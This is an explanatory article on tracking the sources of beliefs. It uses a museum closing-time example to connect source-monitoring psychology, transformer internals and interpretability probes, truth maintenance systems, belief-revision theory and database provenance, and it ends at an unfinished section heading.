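# Belief Provenance in Symbolic Systems and Source Attribution in Language Models

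## What a record of a belief's source contains

Source attribution is the task of identifying where a claim came from and who vouches for it. Some computer systems do this by keeping records. Truth maintenance systems, which artificial intelligence researchers developed from the late 1970s, store each conclusion with the reasons for it, and databases that track provenance can trace an answer back to the entries that produced it. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, has no such record built in. It receives instructions, documents and other people's opinions as a single sequence of text, and its answers also draw on what it learned in training. Experiments can test whether it still keeps track of who said what, and they are easier to judge with a clear idea of what a full record would contain.

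Suppose a user asks an assistant when a museum closes. The assistant has the museum's web page, which lists six o'clock, and the transcript of a phone call in which a staff member gave the same time. The user has also mentioned in passing that Ana thinks the museum closes at five.

Six is the sensible answer, perhaps with a word about Ana. The bookkeeping behind it takes more care. Let a *belief record* be a stored claim together with its holder, its source, its justification and its current status. For the two closing times it would look roughly like this:

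| | "The museum closes at six" | "The museum closes at five" |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The museum, going by its page and its staff | Ana, if the user is right about her |
| Who passed it on? | The web page and the phone call | The user |
| What does it rest on? | Two statements from the museum | Nothing the assistant can see |
| What falls if a source drops out? | Without the page, the call still supports it | Without the user's remark, there is no reason to ascribe it to Ana |

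The *holder* is the person, text or system that takes a claim to be true. The *source* is where the claim came from, such as a speaker, a document, a tool, an inference or training data. The example of Ana and the user shows why a record needs separate entries for the two. The user has made a claim about Ana and may have no view about the museum. If the user misheard her, the assistant should drop its belief about Ana and leave any belief about the closing time unchanged.

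A *justification* is a recorded reason that links a conclusion to the beliefs behind it, and *retraction* means withdrawing a belief along with any conclusions that have no other support. The web page and the call both support six o'clock, but the member of staff may have read the hours off the page. If so, an error on the page is also an error in the call, and both supports fail together. The record must therefore link the call back to the page, because a bare list of two sources would hide this dependence.

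The entries can also vary independently in what the assistant says. "It closes at six" is its *own claim*, made in its own voice. "Ana thinks it closes at five" is a *reported claim*, which the assistant can repeat without endorsing. The assistant can also endorse a claim without having relied on the person who made it. If it took its answer from the web page and didn't use the transcript, it agrees with the member of staff and could correctly cite her, but deleting the call from its input would not change the answer. It may also have relied on neither source. A famous museum's closing time could be *parametric knowledge*, something the model can state from its weights (the numbers fixed in training) without a document in its input. The assistant can therefore cite a source that does contain the answer, even though the answer came from somewhere else.

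### Reading a source off a record, or working it out

Suppose someone asks the assistant a week later where it got six o'clock. If it made a note when the page arrived, it can read the note back. This is *recorded attribution*, which means naming a source from a trace stored when the claim came in or when the assistant used it. If it kept only the fact, it can still answer "the web page" by reasoning that opening hours usually come from web pages. This is *reconstructed attribution*, which means inferring a source afterwards from cues such as style or plausibility. Here both methods give the same correct answer. They would give different answers only if the cue misled, for instance if the hours had come from the phone call alone.

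People often infer where their memories and beliefs came from. The standard account comes from the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, who use that term for the processes by which people attribute memories, knowledge and beliefs to their origins. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, explain that a memory typically carries no label for its source, so people judge the source from the memory's features. Memories of things seen or heard tend to hold more perceptual detail, and memories of things imagined hold more traces of the effort of imagining them, so people take a vivid memory to be of a real event. Most of these judgments are quick, but some are slower, as when someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day.

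People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. In a belief record, this error would be an inference recorded as testimony. According to Johnson and Mitchell, accurate attributions arise through the same mechanisms as mistaken ones, so naming the right source does not show that a person had stored a label for it. Labelling beliefs as they form would also be hard. *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance* gives the example of someone who watches a weather report and comes to believe that it will rain. The belief might count as perception of the map, hearsay from the presenter, or an inference from both.

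People do remember details of the original episode, but experimenters have to separate that memory from plausible guessing. *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing* (Wulff, 2020) describes how Kuhlmann and colleagues did this. Participants read statements typical of young or old adults from two speakers, one introduced as young and the other as old. Each speaker made equally many statements of both types, so a speaker's age did not predict which type they had made. Participants who could not remember the speaker still chose the one who fitted the stereotype more often than chance. Researchers can then use a statistical model of the responses to estimate memory and guessing separately. Tests of language models need the same precaution, because a model that has learned what web pages usually contain can score well on attribution without any record of the source.

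Working with a chatbot makes it harder for people to remember where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI chatbot. A week later, they asked participants whether each idea and sentence had come from them or the chatbot. Participants had the most trouble when one had supplied the idea and the other had written the sentence. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of attributing an idea correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote it up, and 86% lower when the person supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote it up. Because these figures are odds, the share of correct answers fell by less. Participants also overestimated their accuracy.

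Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task to six open-weight models. The model either copied the second word of a pair or made one up, and then had to say whether the word was supplied or its own. When the question came within the same trial, every model identified its own words every time. Ranjan and colleagues attributed this to simple retrieval, since the word was still in the context. When they held the questions back until after a whole block of pairs, average accuracy fell to 48% on the models' own words, about chance, against 66% on supplied words. These are mid-sized models, well below the strongest of late 2026, and the exact figures may not carry over. But the pattern bears on the museum case, where the assistant's whole conversation is in some sense its record, because the assistant may have the relevant text in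 that record and still fail to find it.

### How a transformer carries the text

Almost all current language models are transformers, and what they can do with a source depends on how they process text. A transformer splits its input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as first mixing information across the sequence, a step known as attention, and then transforming each token's vector separately. Attention is the only step at which one token can affect another.

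Each step adds its result to the vector already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the vector for a token after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what attention contributed at layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what the separate transformation contributed. The vectors that a model computes in this way, at each layer for each token, are its *activations*.

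Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights $a_{ti}$ that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values, $\sum_{i \le t} a_{ti} v_i$. So in "Ana thinks it closes at five", the vector at "five" can include information from "Ana" and "thinks" but not from anything later. If the user then adds that it was Ben who thought so, the vectors at "five" stay the same, and the correction can take effect only through later tokens. A system that supports retraction can instead go back and change the entry.

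To write an answer, the model predicts one token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. This cache is the closest thing a running model has to a record of the conversation. It has an entry for every token at every layer, but no separate entry for a claim and no field for who holds it or where it came from. Anything the model retains about Ana must be encoded in the cached keys and values, in a form that attention can retrieve at later tokens.

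Chat systems mark some sources explicitly. Special tokens, in the same stream as the text, show where a message begins and whether it belongs to the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how much these markers vary between model families. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note that messages in the context differ in form only by their role header. The user's remark gets a role header, but Ana doesn't, and neither does a web page that the user pastes into the message, so the model has to work out from the wording that someone other than the user is speaking.

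### What probes, steering and patching can show

Researchers can test whether a model keeps track of who holds a belief by asking it or by examining its activations. For example, they might want to know whether the vector at "five" differs between sentences that assert a closing time and sentences that report someone's opinion of it. They collect many sentences of both kinds, save the activations, and train a *linear probe* to tell the two kinds apart. The probe is a simple classifier of the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, which converts weighted sums of the numbers in the activation $h$ into a prediction. If it does well on new sentences, the distinction is present in the activations, at least in the sense that a simple formula can recover it.

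A probe's success does not show that the model uses the distinction. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also have learned something other than what the researcher intended. If every reported claim in the training set contains the word "thinks", a probe that only detects "thinks" will look like a probe for holders. Researchers often train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. This guards against a probe flexible enough to fit anything, but the problem with "thinks" can only be fixed by using better sentences. A low score does not prove that the information is missing, since the model may encode it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect.

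To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change something and watch the output. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations or removes one. Researchers often average the activations over reported claims, subtract the average over asserted ones, and add a multiple of the resulting vector $v$ while the model runs: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. If the assistant then starts or stops giving Ana's five o'clock as the museum's own hours, the direction has a causal influence on the behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard this only as evidence of influence. The added vector may change several things at once or act through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and a direction found on one set of texts can fail on another. If removing a direction changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the information, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

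*Patching* is more targeted and copies activations from one run into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting some of its activations with the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this layer by layer locates the parts of the model that carry the difference between the landmarks. A museum version might use one text in which Ana thinks five and Ben thinks six, and another with the names swapped, asking each time what Ana thinks.

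Copying activations from a run that works into one that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs the activations that were replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. They also warn that backup components can take over when the usual one fails. In one case they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the loss, so a component responsible for most of the behaviour appeared responsible for less than a third of it. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. A result about Ana and Ben holds for sentences like the ones tested, but may not extend to a long document with several speakers.

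All of these methods require access to a model's activations, so most published results concern open-weight models much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. Li and colleagues tested 25 such models and found that a model can represent the source of a message internally without using that information when asked about it. They put the same text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system message. In 13 models, the internal representations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two, but six of those 13 failed to identify the message as their own when asked who had written it. The other seven identified it correctly. Li and colleagues edited six of those seven, and overwriting a few directions per layer removed this ability in all six.

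## Justifications: how truth maintenance systems record reasons and withdraw conclusions

The belief record for the museum's closing time lists what each claim rests on and which claims lose support if a source is removed. A program that stores the first can compute the second, and Jon Doyle, then a graduate student at MIT, worked out how. His *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) described the basic operation as attaching a justification to a fact, and he published the full algorithm in 1979. The name "truth maintenance" is misleading because the method doesn't compare beliefs with the world. Doyle changed it to "reason maintenance" in 1980, but people kept using the old name.

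A truth maintenance system works alongside a problem solver, the program that does the reasoning. Each time the problem solver draws a conclusion, it sends the truth maintenance system the conclusion and the beliefs used to reach it. The truth maintenance system stores these and works out which conclusions currently have support. It does not use the meaning of these statements, so "The museum closes at six" is a node in a network that could equally be labeled with a number.

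### Labels and what they depend on

Doyle's system gives every node one of two labels. The IN nodes are the current beliefs, and all the rest are OUT. The labels follow from the justifications, which Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes as triples $(I, O, c)$. Here $c$ is the conclusion, $I$ is a list of nodes that must be IN (the IN-list), and $O$ is a list of nodes that must be OUT (the OUT-list). If $N$ is the set of nodes that are IN, each justification imposes the rule

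$$\text{if } I \subseteq N \text{ and } O \cap N = \emptyset, \text{ then } c \in N.$$

The OUT-list allows a program to take something for granted until it learns otherwise. The museum's page, for example, is a good reason to expect a six o'clock closing unless there is a holiday notice. Suppose the user now asks whether arriving on the 5:30 bus leaves time for a visit. The problem solver might report these justifications:

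| Conclusion | IN-list | OUT-list |
|---|---|---|
| The museum closes at six | The page lists six | There is a holiday notice |
| The museum closes at six | A staff member said six on the phone | (empty) |
| Arriving at 5:30 leaves time | The museum closes at six; the bus is punctual | (empty) |

The page, the call and the punctual bus are premises. Each has a justification with both lists empty, so it is IN regardless of how the other nodes are labeled. Nothing supports the holiday notice, so that node is OUT. Both justifications for six o'clock are therefore valid, and so is the one for the 5:30 arrival.

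OUT means only that the system has no valid reason for the node, not that the node is false. "The museum does not close at six" would be a separate node with its own justifications. Mason (1992), in *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, points out that a statement and its negation can both be IN or both be OUT in Doyle's system, and that the problem solver has to detect the contradiction.

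Now suppose the museum takes the page down, and later the staff member rings back to say she was thinking of another building. The labels change as follows:

| Node | At the start | Page withdrawn | Call withdrawn too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page lists six | IN | OUT | OUT |
| There is a holiday notice | OUT | OUT | OUT |
| A staff member said six on the phone | IN | IN | OUT |
| The museum closes at six | IN | IN | OUT |
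| The bus is punctual | IN | IN | IN |
| Arriving at 5:30 leaves time | IN | IN | OUT |

Doyle described his relabelling procedure informally. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, restates it as explicit steps and adds a routine for removing a justification, which the original lacked. For each IN node, the system keeps one valid justification as its current support. Suppose the current support for "closes at six" is the page. When the page loses its justification, the procedure collects every node whose current support depends on it, directly or indirectly, and sets them all to "unknown". Here, those nodes are the closing time and the 5:30 arrival. It then relabels each node whose status it can determine. The closing time still has a valid justification from the call, so it becomes IN again, with the call as its current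 support, and then so does the 5:30 arrival. If the call had already been the current support, the procedure would have relabelled only the page.

Withdrawing the call leaves the closing time with no valid justification, so the system marks it OUT, along with the 5:30 arrival, which depends on it. The bus stays IN because it never depended on either source. The system keeps the justifications, so if the page comes back, it can mark both conclusions IN again without repeating the reasoning.

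A holiday notice would instead have left the page's node IN, since the page would still list six, but the node would no longer be a valid reason for expecting six today. The call would still support the closing time because its justification makes no exception for holidays. That is right only if the staff member knew about the holiday, which the problem solver has to settle when it writes the justification.

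### Circular reasons

The rule about valid justifications does not by itself prevent circular support. Suppose the problem solver also reasons backwards, concluding that the museum must be open until about six because arriving at 5:30 leaves time. With the page and the call both gone, these two beliefs could still support each other. Labeling both IN would satisfy every justification, although nothing outside the circle supports either.

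Doyle's system forbids this by requiring *well-founded* support. There must be an ordering of the IN nodes in which each node has a valid justification whose IN-list contains only earlier nodes. Premises can come first because their IN-lists are empty. Neither the closing time nor the 5:30 arrival can come before the other, so both must be OUT.

A network that uses OUT-lists may have several acceptable labellings, or none. If summer hours apply unless winter hours do, and winter hours apply unless summer hours do, either one can be IN with the other OUT. Doyle designed the system to choose the labelling closest to the old one, though it only approximates this because the exact choice takes too long to compute. A node whose only justification has that same node in its OUT-list has no acceptable label, because it should be IN if it is OUT, and once IN it loses its justification. Beck shows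 that Doyle's procedure wrongly labels such a node IN, and that it never finishes on some larger loops of this sort. Deciding whether a network has an acceptable labelling is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### From a contradiction back to its assumptions

So far the problem solver has identified which belief to withdraw, but often it can detect only that something is wrong. Suppose a friend of the user writes at 5:45 that the museum's doors are locked. The problem solver finds that this conflicts with the belief that the museum closes at six. It records a justification from the nodes for these two beliefs to a third node, which it marks as a contradiction.

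Early programs dealt with contradictions by undoing their most recent step and trying again, then undoing the step before that, until the contradiction was gone. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes a program that has accepted a hundred assertions when the next one reveals a contradiction. If an early assertion is at fault, the program discards and restores dozens of others before reaching it. In 1977, Stallman and Sussman proposed *dependency-directed backtracking*, in which the program instead uses its records of dependence to trace the contradiction back to the assertions that led to it.

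In Doyle's version, the procedure searches back through the supporting justifications for assumptions. An assumption is an IN node whose supporting justification has something in its OUT-list, so it is IN partly because another node is OUT. The procedure picks an assumption and defeats it by giving a new justification to a node in that OUT-list.

In the museum network before the phone call, the search goes from the contradiction to the closing time, which rests on the page and on the absence of a holiday notice. It also reaches the friend's message, but that is a premise, which the procedure never removes, so the closing time is the only candidate. The system adds a justification for "there is a holiday notice", based on "the page lists six" and "the doors are locked at 5:45". The notice comes IN, so the closing time and the contradiction go OUT. The new justification stays in the network,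 so the same conflict cannot arise again in the same way.

Since nobody has seen a holiday notice, a better name for the node would have been "today's hours are unusual". But the record shows that the notice was inferred from the locked doors, so a later reader need not mistake it for something a witness reported.

The repair fails when the phone call is in the network. If the system defeats the page's justification, the call becomes the support for the closing time, and the contradiction returns. The call's justification has an empty OUT-list, so the search finds no assumption to defeat, and Doyle's procedure leaves the contradiction IN. To make the call open to doubt, the programmer would have to put something like "the staff member was mistaken" in its OUT-list.

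Larger networks usually contain several candidates. Doyle's procedure considers only assumptions that do not depend on other assumptions, and picks one. Mason calls the choice arbitrary and notes that the system may have to repeat the process if the contradiction reappears. Shapiro describes a later system, SNeBR, that shows the user all the candidates and lets the user choose. Tracing the dependencies narrows down the candidates, but deciding between a web page and a staff member takes a judgment about which is more reliable, and the justifications do not provide one.

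### Labels made of assumptions

Doyle's labels describe one state of belief at a time. To find out what would follow if the page were wrong, the program has to withdraw the page, relabel the network, then restore it and relabel the network again. Johan de Kleer, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, found this a poor fit for software that diagnoses faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and derives predictions from those assumptions. It needs to keep contradictory predictions at the same time to identify the faulty component.

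De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, therefore replaced IN and OUT with a list of the circumstances in which a belief holds. He called a set of assumptions an *environment*. A node's *label* lists the smallest environments from which the node follows, given the stored justifications. The label omits larger sets that contain one of these environments, because whatever follows from some assumptions still follows when more are added.

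His basic system has no OUT-lists, so an "unless" has to become an assumption too. To keep the museum example short, let *page* stand for the assumption that the page gives today's hours correctly, holidays included. Let *call* stand for the assumption that the staff member was right, and *bus* for the assumption that the bus is punctual. Either of the first two is enough for the closing time, so its label is

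$$L(\text{closes at six}) = \{\{\text{page}\}, \{\text{call}\}\}.$$

The 5:30 arrival needs both the closing time and the bus. To compute its label, the system picks one environment from the label of each belief in the justification, takes their union, and does so for every possible combination. The bus contributes $\{\text{bus}\}$ each time, which gives

$$L(\text{5:30 leaves time}) = \{\{\text{page}, \text{bus}\}, \{\text{call}, \text{bus}\}\}.$$

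If the conclusion has several justifications, the system pools the results and deletes any environment that contains a smaller one. Suppose the staff member had added that the 5:30 bus leaves plenty of time even when it runs late. The call alone would then be enough to support the conclusion, so the system would add $\{\text{call}\}$ to the label and delete $\{\text{call}, \text{bus}\}$.

This system needs no special check for circular justifications. An environment passed around a circle returns either unchanged or with extra assumptions, so it adds nothing to the label where it started. A circle with no outside support never receives an environment.

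A contradiction also has a label. Suppose the staff member made no extra remark, but the museum's page warns that roadworks are delaying the 5:30 bus. Then the page cannot be right if the bus is on time. The system records $\{\text{page}, \text{bus}\}$ as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and removes it and every larger set containing it from all labels. The label of the 5:30 arrival is now just $\{\{\text{call}, \text{bus}\}\}$, and the closing time keeps both of its environments. Doyle's system would have had to put the page or the bus OUT, if it found an assumption it could defeat. De Kleer objected that this was overzealous, because the contradiction rules out only conclusions that depend on both assumptions.

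De Kleer's worked example shows both deletions. One belief has the label $\{\{A,B\},\{B,C,D\}\}$, another has $\{\{A,C\},\{D,E\}\}$, and a third belief follows from the two together. The four unions of a set from each label are $\{A,B,C\}$, $\{A,B,D,E\}$, $\{A,B,C,D\}$ and $\{B,C,D,E\}$. The system deletes $\{A,B,C,D\}$ because it contains $\{A,B,C\}$, and $\{A,B,D,E\}$ because it contains $\{A,B,E\}$, which is already recorded as a nogood. The third belief's label is therefore $\{\{A,B,C\},\{B,C,D,E\}\}$.

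The program can now withdraw an assumption without relabelling any beliefs. It checks whether a belief's label contains an environment made up entirely of assumptions it still accepts. If it gives up the page but accepts the call and the bus, the closing time still holds because its label contains $\{\text{call}\}$. It no longer holds if the program accepts only the bus. The program can run these two checks in either order, or compare their results. Mason mentions using this to explore the views of several agents, and later systems developed the idea into separate belief spaces.

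Withdrawing a justification is harder. If the inference from six o'clock to the 5:30 arrival turns out to be a mistake, every label and nogood computed from it may be wrong, and removing a nogood can restore environments throughout the network. De Kleer advised adding an extra assumption, such as "this inference is sound", to any justification that might need to be withdrawn. The program can then withdraw the inference by declaring that assumption a nogood.

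The drawback of this approach is the size of the labels, since $n$ assumptions allow $2^n$ possible environments and labels grow exponentially in the worst case. Even ordinary networks can show this growth. If a conclusion needs ten facts and each fact has two independent sources, its label has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ environments, one for each way of choosing a source for every fact. With twenty facts, the label has more than a million. For the same twenty facts, Doyle's system would store 41 justifications, two for each fact and one for the conclusion.

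De Kleer thought his system practical even with a thousand assumptions, because most combinations never come up and a small nogood can eliminate a great many. Mason's group built a system much like de Kleer's to interpret signals, and she reports that "it ran like a snail". The program spent most of its running time handling the records of dependence, and became usable after the group simplified them. She advised matching the system to the problem. De Kleer's labels are useful when a program needs most of the possible solutions, but wasteful when it needs only one or two.

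### Whether reasons are worth storing

People seem to manage without recording their reasons, and some philosophers have argued that they are right to. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman held that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes and disputes this principle. Harman used it against the idea that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, but the limits of memory are also an argument against keeping the reasons for a belief once it is settled. According to Doyle's summary, Harman also appealed to experiments in which people rarely remembered their reasons and often kept a belief after its evidence had been discredited. Harman thought a person may go on accepting something until there is a special reason to stop.

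Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, describes the pattern of reasoning in which one of two ways to revise beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. Even if this argument works for people, it applies poorly to computers, which can easily store a list of premises. Doyle made much the same reply. He accepted that his system was a poor model of human psychology, but he had set out to build a useful mechanism, and people might prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it gets better results.

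Balcerak Jackson and colleagues argue that any rule about avoiding clutter concerns which questions to take up, not which beliefs to form. Once the question of whether a neighbour will take an umbrella has come up and the answer is obvious, there is nothing wrong with forming the belief, however useless it is. Something similar holds for recording reasons. A program that has just drawn a conclusion already has the premises to hand, so recording them takes very little work. Storing the records and keeping the labels up to date takes more.

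Peter Gärdenfors argued more directly, in passages that Doyle quotes, that the burden of tracking the sources of beliefs far outweighs the benefits, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 2011, a reprint of a 1990 paper) compares two theories of how beliefs should change. On the *foundations* theory, a person should hold a belief only while there is a satisfactory reason for it, and Doyle's system is the standard example. On the *coherence* theory, which Gärdenfors and Harman preferred, a belief's origin doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the rest, and new information should disturb as few beliefs as possible.

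He also thought that a coherence theory could recover most of the information in the reasons. With Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson he had developed a theory, known as AGM after their initials, that sets out conditions a rational change of belief should satisfy. In Gärdenfors's version, the person has a ranking of how reluctant they would be to give up each statement, which he called *epistemic entrenchment*. When someone gives up a belief $\alpha$ that logic alone does not guarantee, another of their beliefs $\beta$ survives exactly when

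$$\alpha < \alpha \lor \beta,$$

that is, when "$\alpha$ or $\beta$" is more entrenched than $\alpha$. Let $\alpha$ be "the page is right" and $\beta$ "the museum closes at six". If the page is the only source, the two sides are equally entrenched and the closing time goes when the page does. If the call supports it too, the disjunction is more entrenched and the closing time stays. The ranking gives the same answers as Doyle's labels without listing any reasons.

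Doyle's best objection is that the ranking fails to identify the reasons for a belief that has more than one. Gärdenfors had discussed a definition on which $\alpha$ is a reason for $\beta$ if giving up $\alpha$ always means giving up $\beta$. In the museum case, the page and the call each support the closing time, so giving up either one leaves that belief in place, and by this definition neither is a reason for it. The method therefore fails in the cases where a record of sources would be most useful. Gärdenfors knew that the definition was imperfect, since it also allows reasons to be circular, and he hoped for a better one.

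Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had given no figures for computational effort. Without OUT-lists, the time needed to update the labels grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, while with them the worst case in a typical system is exponential. But revising beliefs with an entrenchment ranking can also take exponential time, even if the ranking never changes, and a ranking that reflects the reasons has to change whenever they do. Doyle could not say exactly how much effort those updates take. He argued only that if a ranking captures everything in the reasons, keeping it current should take about as much effort as keeping the reasons.

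He also showed that his system could imitate the policy Harman recommended. If "the museum closes at six" is given one more justification, with an empty IN-list and "someone has directly challenged this" in its OUT-list, it stays IN after the page and the call have gone, until someone directly challenges it. A program can also record reasons without always following them. Doyle and Wellman had described a system that consults its stored reasons only when that seems convenient.

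Later work sympathetic to the coherence theory moved closer to the foundations theory. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues, on the coherence theory's own terms, that it is irrational to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was bad. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with treating a person's beliefs as a logically closed set, which is the usual way to set up AGM. It attributes the incompatibility to ignoring the difference between derived and underived beliefs, which justifications record.

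The value of storing reasons depends mostly on how often sources fail, and Gärdenfors's premise looks weak for an assistant that reads web pages and listens to users. According to Shapiro, a knowledge base usually needs revising when sources contradict each other, the world changes, or a source retracts a claim. All three happen often with web pages and users. Harman's policy might suit a person who half remembers a museum's hours, but it suits an assistant less well if the museum has just corrected its page and the assistant cannot tell which of its answers relied on the old one.

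Harman also thought that someone who finds a contradiction and cannot easily resolve it may have to live with it for a while. Harman (1984) advised keeping it fairly isolated. De Kleer's nogoods offer a mechanical way to do that, but only if the system records which assumptions each belief depends on.

### The limits of the guarantee

These systems guarantee that when a belief is retracted, every belief that depended on it is also withdrawn, however long the chain of inferences, unless it has other support. For Doyle's system, this holds as long as the network contains none of the troublesome loops through OUT-lists. The guarantee covers only the justifications in the store.

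A well-founded justification does not guarantee that its premises are true. Shapiro says that no system that reasons from a store of assertions can ensure that an assertion in the store is true. If the page has been wrong for months, the closing time will have had a well-founded justification throughout. The labels record what follows from the page, so someone outside the system has to check whether the page is correct.

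Nor can the system tell whether the problem solver reported its reasons correctly. If the staff member read the hours off the page, the problem solver should have put the page in the IN-list of the call's justification. Otherwise, withdrawing the page leaves the closing time IN. De Kleer's labels show the same mistake in another form. With the dependence recorded, the call's route to six o'clock needs $\{\text{page}, \text{call}\}$, which contains $\{\text{page}\}$ and so drops out. The correct label is $\{\{\text{page}\}\}$. (Databases that track provenance can keep such redundant routes as well, because they record how the inputs combined.)

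A problem solver can also list a reason it never used, as a language model does when it answers from its training and cites a page that happens to agree. The truth maintenance system would store that justification like any other. If the page changed, the system would withdraw the answer, but the model might produce it again.

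## Provenance: how databases trace an answer back to its sources

A truth maintenance system relies on the problem solver to report its reasons correctly. A database can avoid this dependence because it derives the answers itself. It answers a query by combining rows of its tables through a few known operations, so it can record which rows went into each result as it computes that result. Database researchers call this record the result's *provenance*.

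Suppose the assistant keeps its facts about the museum in a small database. The table of opening hours has two rows that give six o'clock as the closing time, row $a$ from the museum's page and row $b$ from the phone call. Another table lists buses, and its row $t$ has one arriving at 5:30. One query looks up when the museum closes. A second query combines the two tables to find buses that arrive at least twenty minutes before closing, and it returns the 5:30 bus.

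### Where, why and how

Asking where a query result came from can mean different things, and *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) separated two of them. *Where-provenance* is the place in the source data from which the query copied a value. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced whether the result appeared. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains why-provenance through *witnesses*, where each witness is a set of input rows sufficient to produce the result. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added *how-provenance*, which also records how the query combined the rows.

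| | Closing time: six | Bus that leaves time: 5:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | The closing-time cells of rows $a$ and $b$ | The arrival cell of row $t$ |
| Why | $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$ | $\{a, t\}$ or $\{b, t\}$ |
| How | $a + b$ | $(a + b)t$ |

The query copied "5:30" from the bus table, so the where-provenance of that value leaves out the museum's hours, even though the bus would not be in the answer without them. Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues describe a travel site with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query for agencies that offer boat trips matches rows with the same agency name, so it can copy the name from either table. The answer is the same either way, but the where-provenance of the name is different.

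An older notion, *lineage*, puts all the contributing rows into a single set. For the 5:30 bus this would be $\{a, b, t\}$, which does not show that the page and the call can replace each other but nothing can replace the bus row. Green and colleagues give an example in which two results both have the lineage $\{r, s\}$, but one can be computed from $r$ alone and the other from $s$ alone. If $r$ turns out to be unreliable, only the second result should survive, and lineage does not show which one that is.

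### One expression for several questions

Green and colleagues noticed that existing, separate methods for counting duplicate rows, tracking uncertain rows and handling probabilities did nearly the same calculation. Each method attached an annotation to every row, then added annotations when a result had alternative derivations and multiplied them when a derivation used several rows together. If the annotations are variables, the calculation produces a polynomial. The polynomial for the closing time is $a + b$, because either source is enough, and the polynomial for the 5:30 bus is $(a + b)t$, because it also needs the bus row.

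The annotations have to form a *commutative semiring*, a set with an addition and a multiplication where order and grouping don't matter and multiplication distributes over addition. The set contains a 0 and a 1. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. An absent row has the annotation 0. Green and colleagues proved that a standard list of query rewrites all leave the annotations unchanged exactly when these laws hold. The laws do not include $a + a = a$, since a database that counts duplicates has to distinguish one copy from two.

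The same polynomial answers different questions when the variables and the two operations are given different meanings:

| Question | Values of $a$, $b$, $t$ | Addition | Multiplication | Closing time | 5:30 bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we still derive it if we distrust the page? | false, true, true | or | and | true | true |
| How many derivations does it have? | 1, 1, 1 | sum | product | 2 | 2 |
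| What clearance does a reader need? | public, secret, confidential | the less restricted | the more restricted | public | confidential |

Green and colleagues also proved that running a query on the variables and filling in the values afterwards gives the same result as running it on the values from the start. A database can therefore store the polynomial and evaluate it later, when someone finds out which source was bad.

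*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a working system of this kind, an extension to the widely used database PostgreSQL. The system stores the expressions as a graph of shared operations and evaluates them on request. In the paper's benchmarks, queries with provenance tracking took about two to three times as long overall as queries without it. If a query contains an operation that ProvSQL cannot track, ProvSQL returns an error instead of an inadequate record. This tracking depends on queries being built from operations whose effect on each row is known. A language model's computation is not built from such operations, so tracing its outputs to training documents takes other methods.

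### Why probabilities need the Boolean expression

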